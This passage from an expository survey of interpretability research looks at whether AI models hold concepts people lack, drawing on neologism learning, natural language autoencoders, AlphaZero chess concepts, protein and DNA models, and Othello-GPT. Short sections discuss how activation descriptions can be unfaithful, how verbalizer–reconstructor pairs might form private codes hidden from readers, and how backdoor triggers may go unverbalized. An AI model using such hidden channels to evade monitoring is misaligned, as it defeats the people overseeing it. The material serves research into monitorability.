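The model under study can also help with the naming. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) turned the earlier proposal to coin words for machine concepts into a method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as a vector, called an embedding. The researchers add one new word to the vocabulary. They write questions that end by using this word to request a kind of answer, and pair them with answers that show the intended concept. They then train only the new word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until the word makes the model produce such answers.

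The researchers then ask the model, in plain English, what the new word means. They call its reply a self-verbalization. Because the reply may be invented, they test it by replacing the word with the model's description and measuring whether the model behaves the same way.

In their first example, the researchers trained a new word on single-sentence answers in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Asked for synonyms, Gemma gave "lack", which seemed wrong. But asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, a separate model that had never been trained on the new word, the median fell from 37 to 4. Asked for a lack answer about how to make tiramisu, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat." *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a short account of the work, reports that asking Gemma for a single-sentence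 answer does not produce the same terse tone, so for this model "lack" described the new word better than the researchers' own phrase did.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. They matter for automatic labelling because a person checking labels by eye would have rejected this one. Substitution tests a label by its effect on the model, whether or not the label makes sense to people.

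The table shows how well different wordings worked for some of the seven simple concepts tested. A score of 100% means the wording made the model's answers differ from its usual answers as much as the training examples did.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
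| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions usually recovered most of the new word's effect, but single words usually did not. The researchers produced the long descriptions by asking Gemma twelve questions about the word and having a stronger model summarise the replies.

Some odd synonyms are left over from the start of training rather than signs of a hidden meaning. For flattery, wrong answers and the use of "like", training began from the embedding of the word "single". Gemma's synonyms for the word that produced "like" included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These fit "single" much better than the concept, and they had almost no effect in the substitution test. The test is useful because it separates these leftovers from words such as "lack".

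The researchers chose all seven concepts themselves rather than discovering them. In a harder experiment that came closer to discovery, they trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, a property they could compute but that has no obvious description. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt. A word can thus capture a property that is hard to describe, if somebody can collect examples of it. In principle, those examples could be texts that activate an unlabelled feature. But *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* notes that nobody has worked out when models can explain what a new word means, and they may do worse on concepts less closely tied to particular words.

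### Describing activations in sentences

A feature label summarises many texts, whereas an activation verbalizer is a language model that describes a single activation vector in sentences. Researchers insert the vector into the verbalizer's input in place of a word and ask what the vector contains. Ordinary language models can do this to some extent, but training makes them much better at it. Karvonen and colleagues call verbalizers trained to answer questions about activations "activation oracles".

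Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that this training requires questions whose answers researchers already know, so activation oracles share part of the problem with probes. It can also be unclear what a correct answer shows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some of the tasks used to test verbalizers, the descriptions seemed to contain nothing a model couldn't learn from the original text.

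Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a natural language autoencoder, which removes the need for known answers. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate step is English text instead of a list of feature values. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation vector, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study.

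Simple copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained the pair on text summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. They then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions and penalized it for drifting too far from its earlier style. They measured success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always guesses the average activation. Training on the summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

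The method can suggest explanations nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a user whose first language was Russian, long before the model wrote any Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle. The explanation was ordinary, though, so this too was an unspecified concept.

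Descriptions of a model's activations can also contain information the model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so this knowledge was missing only from the weaker model's answers.

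### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Šekrst and Geld object that a natural language autoencoder's description may let the reconstructor recover an activation while being false about what the activation does. The description would then work like a postcode, which identifies a street without saying anything about it.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this. It compared an autoencoder trained on ordinary summaries with one trained on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reward training, the second scored 0.68 and the first 0.70, although 99.3% of the second's claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the first's claims were plausible, down from 21% before that training. This was a small model with little training data, and Anthropic's larger autoencoders do better, especially on broad themes. One likely explanation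 for the similar scores is that they depend mostly on a few true words. Both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier research had found that the part of the description about the last word matters most for reconstruction.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can show that the words in a description have their ordinary meanings. Suppose the verbalizer writes "cat" wherever it would have written "dog" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions is misled.

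Denamganaï also tested the descriptions by asking a language model to tell a true account of a conversation from false versions that changed one or two details. The model closed only 12–25% of the gap between guessing and perfect performance when it had the descriptions of the activations, compared with 92–100% when it had the transcript itself.

### Whether poor reconstruction can reveal what words miss

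A reconstruction score of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variation unexplained, and some of that might be content that English does not capture. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Poor reconstruction may therefore be a sign of unnamed concepts, but it is not enough to show that they exist.

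The alarm would often be false, because the shortfall can have other causes. The score was still rising as training continued, so part of the shortfall comes from limited training. The descriptions are also short, at under 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Bazzani and Mossing add that the reward may favour other information. As reconstruction continued to improve, their autoencoders became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods used in mathematical problems, although people have words for both.

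A description could also score well while missing a concept. If it captured everything except a concept responsible for 1% of the variance, its score would be 0.99. Denamganaï reports a real case of missing information. A linear probe could detect from the activations when a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. After a similar test on another model, Bazzani and Mossing had suspected that activations might contain little information of this kind. The probe result suggests that activations can contain at least some of it even when the descriptions leave it out.

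A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor could also hide an unnamed concept, because reconstruction would be good even though the reader learned nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Denamganaï, however, found evidence of private conventions in one of two autoencoders.

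The part of the activations left over after reconstruction, z − ẑ, would be more informative than the score. Researchers could check whether the same directions keep appearing in it after more training and with longer descriptions, and whether removing them changes the model's behaviour. They could also compare those directions with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If a direction matches a well-labelled feature such as "rabbit", the description has only left out a familiar concept. A direction that affects behaviour but matches no well-labelled feature would be a much better candidate for an unnamed concept.

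## Evidence from chess, biology and mathematics

Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts that people lack. Programs play it far better than people do, and players have spent centuries writing down what they know, so researchers can compare a candidate concept with a large record of human ideas. The results of games also help show whether an idea is good. A new concept would be more valuable in biology or mathematics, but it is harder to tell whether a model has one in those fields.

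### Human concepts in AlphaZero

By 2021 researchers had found human concepts in several neural networks. Some neurons, for example, responded to snow or mountain tops. McGrath and colleagues, who first published their AlphaZero study that year, saw reasons this might not hold for stronger systems. The earlier networks had learned from human data, often with human categories as labels, and none outperformed people. AlphaZero learned without human data and outperformed people at chess.

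The researchers probed for concepts ranging from a passed pawn (one with no enemy pawns in its way) to the overall evaluation of a position. Programmers had already written many of these concepts into conventional chess programs, so a computer could label the positions. This let the researchers test each concept throughout the network and at many points during training.

The probes reconstructed many concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, so the network was computing something relevant to those concepts. Many concepts became readable at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run showed a similar pattern. McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluations. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, mattered most at first, while king safety and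 mobility became important only later.

The reconstructions were incomplete, perhaps because the network used some concepts that people lack, but perhaps also because the probes were simple. McGrath and colleagues treated the familiar concepts as a reason to look further, because they would probably never have understood a network that had nothing in common with human chess.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Lomasov and colleagues probed for six concepts, including control of the centre. The best probes were right about 80–85% of the time in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the later layers as "alien". But the drop in accuracy shows only that the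 concepts became harder for the probes to read. The last layers have to produce a move, and they may drop information about pawns once the network has used it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tried their probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the main pieces start in random places. Accuracy for one concept, a secure forward square for a knight, fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network had memorised patterns without understanding the concept. But the probe was trained only on ordinary chess positions, so the probe, rather than the network, may have relied on familiar patterns.

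### Searching for concepts that people lack

Neither study identified a concept that was new to chess players. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that plays out possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line and many worse ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a worse one. The researchers look for the vector v with the smallest total size of entries, written ‖v‖₁, that scores the preferred line higher at every step:

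minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ > v·z⁻ₜ for every t

Suppose the activations are (1, 4, 2) and then (3, 5, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 2, 2) and then (3, 1, 6) along the other. The vector v = (0, 1, 0) works because it gives the preferred line the higher score at both steps, 4 against 2 and then 5 against 1. Neither of the other two entries would work alone. Keeping v small favours concepts that depend on few activations, and comparing the preferred line with several worse ones makes an accidental match less likely. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality, so the preferred line must score lower.

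The researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Any concept behind the stronger version's choice had probably emerged late in training. To choose which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through the network. In one late layer, the positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from grandmasters' games spanned 7,857. The raw positions spanned nearly the same number, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters.

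Most of the vectors found this way are of little interest, because they represent known concepts or apply only to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first was teachability, meaning whether another AI system could learn the concept from examples. For each concept, the researchers collected positions in which v favoured AlphaZero's chosen line. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student, to match the final version's moves on some of these positions, then tested it on the rest. Before training, a student had to agree with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, so that figure does not estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts are impossible to teach.

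Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples shown, 50 passes through a small set of positions taught a student as much about the concept as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But the students trained on a concept also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from better training material rather than from the particular concept.

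The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector v from the main directions in the grandmasters' games, and then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both.

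A concept can pass the novelty filter without being new to people. Both sets of games went through AlphaZero's network, so the filter compares what happens on the board, not what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get to use it because good opponents prevent it.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

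| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a third of which were the repeats with solutions. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because if each concept counts once, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is probably still above zero,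 but the evidence is weaker than reported.

All the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to the concept puzzles between the two tests. With no control group, the gains may have other causes. The later puzzles could have been easier by chance, since the researchers assigned puzzles to the tests at random and each test had only four per concept. The first test may also have taught the players to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same final test, a comparison the researchers did make for the AI students.

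An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This standard is reasonable because AlphaZero plays so well, but it treats every other good move as a mistake. Schut and colleagues point out that people also choose moves to exploit an opponent's weaknesses or shortage of time, while AlphaZero is trained to play optimally.

A player might also find AlphaZero's move by calculation, without having the concept. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether a person can predict a machine concept's value on new examples. In chess, researchers could show players a mixture of positions and ask which ones belong to the concept. A player who did this well would have learned where the concept applies.

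The filters also limit what the study can show about alien concepts. Schut and colleagues tested people only on concepts that another AI system had already learned from a small set of examples, so success with those concepts does not show that people could learn AlphaZero's others. The researchers fairly call the result a proof of concept. The study makes it likely that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's internals, but it does not establish exactly what they learned.

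### New concepts and new combinations

One of the concepts concerns improving the position of one's pieces and exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, then retreats it to the grandmaster's square after a black pawn advances to attack it. This seems to waste a move, but it weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White is then better because the pawn has advanced, and would be losing if it were still on its old square.

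Chess players have names for every part of this plan: provoking a weakness, sacrificing a queen and attacking an exposed king. Schut and colleagues say AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against ordinary chess principles. They add that describing any concept in words will make it sound familiar, because words refer to ideas people already have.

A combination of old ideas can still be a new concept. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. The words "attack" and "two" are enough to describe it, but players benefit from treating it as a single idea. A combination counts as a useful concept if it recurs and recognising it helps. The AI students' success suggests that the examples have something useful in common, but Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what their two main examples share. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none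 of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

AlphaZero might also have the same concepts as people but weigh them differently. Schut and colleagues suggest that players develop fixed expectations about which ideas matter in a given position, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. A grandmaster who learned to take sacrifices more seriously would find more of AlphaZero's moves. That would be real knowledge, but it would correct how the grandmaster uses existing concepts rather than add a new one.

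Schut and colleagues drew a graph of the connections between concept vectors to relate a new concept to known ones without naming it. The concept behind the bishop puzzle had links to "space", which is how much of the board a player controls, and to "recapture". These links help narrow down what the concept is, but many chess plans involve gaining space and recapturing pieces.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied a similar contrast to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A sparse autoencoder separated features common to good and bad lines of play from features that distinguished them. Poupart then picked two features and interpreted them by looking at the positions that activated them most. One seemed to track the safety of pieces and the other threats by a rook, both familiar ideas to club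 players. The search did not require named concepts, but interpreting the features this way still favoured concepts that already had names. Schut and colleagues avoided this by teaching concepts through examples, without describing them.

### Learning from an engine without opening it

People can also learn from a superhuman program's games. Chess masters who studied AlphaZero's games noticed that it often advances the pawn at the edge of the board towards a castled king to restrict the king's movement. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus also produced new ideas that changed how experts play. Nobody had to look inside a network to find these ideas. Interpretability is worth the extra effort only if some ideas are hard to spot in the games.

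Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested how well concepts can be found without examining a model's internals. They asked language models to write short programs that each check whether a position has some property, or motif. A motif was useful if it appeared more often among 100,000 winning positions than among 100,000 losing ones. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" was true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. Eight models produced 192 motifs in total.

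Because the motifs are programs, they do not need names. Many nonetheless describe familiar advantages, such as extra material or a pair of bishops. Some combine several familiar ideas, and a few are odd. One counts material only on the 16 central squares. Another compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. Neither has a standard name in chess, but anyone who knows the rules can learn either in a minute. Some unnamed concepts are therefore trivial to learn, but it is harder to find one that is also valuable.

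Press and Golubev then used the motifs to explain why Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, rates one move above another. A good motif should be true of positions after the better move, but false of positions after the worse move and of similar positions where the advantage is gone. Each motif's score was its lowest accuracy on these three groups. The best model averaged 0.296, compared with 0.031 when it invented motifs for each position directly. Chess masters preferred the new method's explanations 59.9% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) included an even split.

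A score of 0.296 leaves most of Stockfish's preferences unexplained, but much of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong motif rather than lacking a good one. Choosing the best available motif for each position with hindsight, across all eight models, would have raised the score to 0.660. The unexplained preferences could reflect ideas nobody has described, but Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second, and some of its preferences may come from calculation that no short concept sums up.

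### Proteins, genomes and blood tests

A biological model can reveal two kinds of unrecorded information. The first is a new instance of a known category, such as a binding site that no database lists. This can be valuable, but biologists already have a word for it. The second is a way of grouping things that biologists have never used, and only this kind would be an unnamed concept.

Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, has a feature that could help biologists find unrecorded examples of a concept they already have. Its developers used a sparse autoencoder and linked the feature to prophages, which are viral DNA sequences lodged in the genomes of bacteria. If the feature is active on a stretch of DNA that nobody has marked as a prophage, that stretch may be a prophage missing from the databases. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested the feature on its own collection of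 genomes. In some genomes the feature was active just where the prophages were, but in others it produced constant background noise or was active in the wrong places. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, slightly below the 0.680 of a classifier built on Evo 2. Any new prophage suggested by the feature would need separate confirmation.

Protein models are a more promising place to look for new categories. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and short patterns in the chain, called motifs, often serve a particular function, such as binding to another molecule. The main database of motifs in complex organisms lists only about 350. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 40,960 features on a protein model and encouraged each feature to be active on neighbouring amino acids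 together.

For half of the 270 known motifs checked, the best feature had a score of at least 0.88, which is the chance that the feature is more active on a random amino acid inside the motif than on one outside it. Only 146 features matched a known motif very closely, while 6,421 were consistently active on short stretches of protein. Thousands of features therefore track patterns that don't closely match any known motif. About 400 of these are uninteresting because they respond almost exclusively to one type of amino acid. Others respond to repeated sequences whose function, if any, is unknown.

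One feature is a more interesting candidate for a new category. It detects 25 motifs that all occur at one end of the protein chain. It does not respond to every protein's end, since it was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there but in 39% of proteins chosen at random. It might track something that functional ends of proteins have in common, or it might equally track a simple difference in their amino acids, and only experiments could show which. Hou and colleagues also found 1,404 features that together improved predictions of how mutations affect a protein's stability, including in proteins they had set aside for testing. They used these features to design more stable proteins, but assessed the designs only by computer.

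The number of unlabelled features in a model is a poor measure of how much new biology it contains. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts protein structures and answers questions about what proteins do. The paper compares 16,384 features from the model with more than 9,000 known properties of proteins. Only 13.7% of the features met the standard for a label, and most of those detected a family of proteins or a part that its members share. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of another protein model and sorted them into 14 kinds, such as binding sites and structural motifs. The two studies used different labelling rules as well as different models. A strict standard can leave a feature unlabelled even when it represents known biology, and a language model that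 has to describe every feature may give a familiar name to an unfamiliar one.

The best-documented biological discovery of this type concerns a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studies Pleiades, a model that reads DNA fragments from a patient's blood. Existing research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, and the researchers expected Pleiades to rely on it. Using probes, they found that the model encoded both methylation and fragment length. They then used a sparse autoencoder and found that nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to detect the disease, and that all nine closely followed fragment length.

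To test this, the researchers built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. They trained it on 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Given one person with the disease and one without, it ranked them correctly about 78% of the time. Similar classifiers based on methylation or on which cells the DNA came from reached 55% and 54%, hardly better than guessing. The final version, which combined all three kinds of information, scored 84% for Alzheimer's but only 51% for Parkinson's, so it was not just detecting brain disease in general.

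These figures are very uncertain because they come from 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 56% to 95% and overlaps with the interval for methylation. Goodfire cautions that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. It says validation in larger groups is under way.

Fragment length is a familiar measure, despite the word "novel" in the title. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* describes it as one of the most thoroughly studied properties of DNA in the blood, with great promise for detecting cancer. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) had already reported measurements of it in 48 stroke patients. The link to Alzheimer's is new. The researchers had already probed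 for fragment length, so they needed the autoencoder only to discover how much the model relied on it. If the link holds up, it will be a valuable finding that can be described in existing vocabulary.

The biological evidence supports discovery-oriented interpretability better than it supports the existence of unnamed concepts, perhaps partly because of how researchers check their findings. They can count a feature as a success as soon as it matches a database entry, but they need an experiment to check one that matches nothing.

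### Proofs found by AI systems

In 2026 AI systems settled long-standing questions in mathematics, including a conjecture related to Erdős's unit-distance problem. A proof seems more informative than a chess move because it includes the reasons for its conclusion. Mathematicians could follow the unit-distance proof, so it used only concepts that they had or could learn. This shows that people can fail to find a result even when they are able to grasp the concepts it depends on.

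It is harder to say whether such a proof contains a new concept or only a new combination of old ones. Mathematicians define every new term using older terms, so by that standard even the concepts that transformed mathematics were combinations of earlier ones. A better test is whether other people can reuse the idea. If mathematicians reuse a construction from an AI system's proof on other problems, it fits Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge, whereas a trick that works only once does not. Mathematicians have had little time to reuse ideas from proofs produced in 2026, so it is too early to conclude much from a lack of new terms.

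*AI Finds A Way* argues that systems trained by reward can invent new knowledge, both in games and in real-world problems, because training reinforces whatever works, whether or not a person has ever tried it. The argument should also apply to a system rewarded for correct proofs. But a language model that writes proofs has usually been trained on a great deal of human mathematics, whereas AlphaZero never saw a human game. The language model's success may come from applying human concepts more persistently and broadly than any person could.

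The written proof cannot settle this, because it is a poor record of how the model found the argument. A model writes a proof to convince a reader or to pass a computer check, and standard terms help with both. Human mathematicians also tidy up their proofs, leaving out the false starts and the hunches that led them to the answer. A computer check establishes that each step follows from the previous ones, but not why the model chose those steps.

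Even in simpler models, the output may not reveal the computation that produced it. The small network that learned modular addition outputs only a number, which doesn't show that the network used a Fourier transform. The language model that wrote "rabbit" at the end of a couplet had represented the word before it began the line, but a reader couldn't tell this from the finished poem. A model might likewise find a proof using a concept nobody has named, then present it in textbook language. That proof could be identical to one the model would write if it had used only textbook concepts.

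The search that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero could be adapted to look for an unnamed mathematical concept. A proof checker can distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, as the result of a game does in chess. Researchers could compare a model's activations on steps that led to a proof with those on steps that did not, and look for a direction that separates them. Mathematicians could then study steps that score highly along that direction and try to solve new problems, alongside a comparison group that had studied ordinary proofs by the same model.

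## Whether a planted testbed can surprise its designers

The designers of a planted testbed score a method against an answer key, which lists only things they thought of. If the method finds something else, they cannot use the key to check whether the finding is real, so they apparently cannot score unexpected findings.

There is a strong case that such tests measure only whether a method can confirm what the designers already know. Designers usually have to describe something before they can plant it, so the answer key is unlikely to contain a concept they have no words for. Judges compare each guess with that description, so a correct finding in unfamiliar terms may not count. Developers also adjust their methods to do well on the tests, which favours methods that find the kinds of thing designers plant.

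This goes slightly too far, because the person using the method has not seen the answer key. If they start without a list of concepts and find the planted content, they have found a concept they did not specify, even though the designers had it in mind. A probe could not have done this. But success on such a test is still only weak evidence about whether the method can find unnamed concepts.

Designers choose a testbed's content, but they may not foresee how the model stores it. A model that tracks temperature could use a single number or separate categories for hot, warm and cold. Training can also have unintended side effects. How much the model can surprise its designers depends on how they made it.

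### Compiled and trained models

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One example program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the letters x, a, c, x, it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model works with vectors of 14 numbers. Twelve represent the input, one records whether the current letter is "x", and one holds the fraction.

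The compiler reserves a separate part of the activations for each variable, and there is no training that could add anything else. The designers therefore know both the content and its form. This gives them an excellent answer key, but the model is very unrealistic, so Lindner and colleagues treat passing tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

A small amount of training produced a surprise. Lindner and colleagues tried to compress their models by training a single matrix that mapped the activations into fewer dimensions. They kept all the other weights fixed and penalised differences between each layer's output and the original. The program for counting "x" fitted into six dimensions instead of 14 without performing worse.

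A program that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the outputs pointed in the same direction. The compiled model had stored each number's place in the sorted list as a row of zeros with a single one, such as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for third place. The compressed model seemed to use a single quantity instead, much as a person would write "3". The concept was still one listed in the answer key, but the model represented it in a different form. Lindner and colleagues saw this as a setback for their compiler, since its labels were no longer exactly right, but also as a chance to learn how networks tend to represent things.

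*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise between compiled and ordinary models, with 86 transformers trained to carry out known computations in specified parts of the network. In other testbeds, the designers set the task and the training data but leave the network to learn its own solution. They can list what it probably has to keep track of, but they can't say in advance how it will do so.

### Othello-GPT

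Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a model that only predicts the next item in a sequence also represents the world that produces the sequence. They used Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

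Othello-GPT is a small, eight-layer language model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no board or rules provided. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The rate was 0.02% for a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not simply memorised games.

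Li and colleagues could check their results against the position on the board, which a short program can work out from the moves. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they had on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations until a probe classified a disc differently, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. They concluded that the model represented the board in a non-linear form and used that representation to predict moves.

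Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same model to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but a linear probe cannot. Suppose one number is +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a second number is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can add its inputs with different weights but cannot multiply them, so it can fail to find the colour even if it can read both numbers. The relative description suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for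 both players.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the model used these directions. When they added a vector to the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the model's list of legal moves averaged 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the vector.

The answer key therefore had the right content, but the first probes were designed for the wrong form. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, though they add that the relative description makes perfect sense in hindsight.

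They also found things that were not on the key. The model unexpectedly represented which discs the latest move had flipped. A person could track a game by applying these changes to the board after every move, but the model has too few layers to do this for a whole game. Late in the game, the model often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it finished working out the board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a shortcut, because most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves by then, but they did not identify it.

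Later studies have largely supported the linear account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) takes it as a starting point for studying single neurons. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained other language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the game and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that models with only one layer contained a linear representation of the board that they did not use to choose moves. A method can therefore find exactly what the answer key lists and still give a wrong account of how the model works.

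### Modular addition

The small network that learned clock arithmetic comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network only memorised these, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it learned to answer nearly all the others.

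A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The researchers instead found repeating waves throughout the network, which led them to this procedure:

1. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113. It does this for several values of k, called frequencies.
2. It adds the angles of the two inputs using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
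3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Relying on only one would be risky, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. For example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer totals about 1.4, while the correct answer totals 5.

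Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others improved it slightly. The network's use of trigonometry for addition was surprising.

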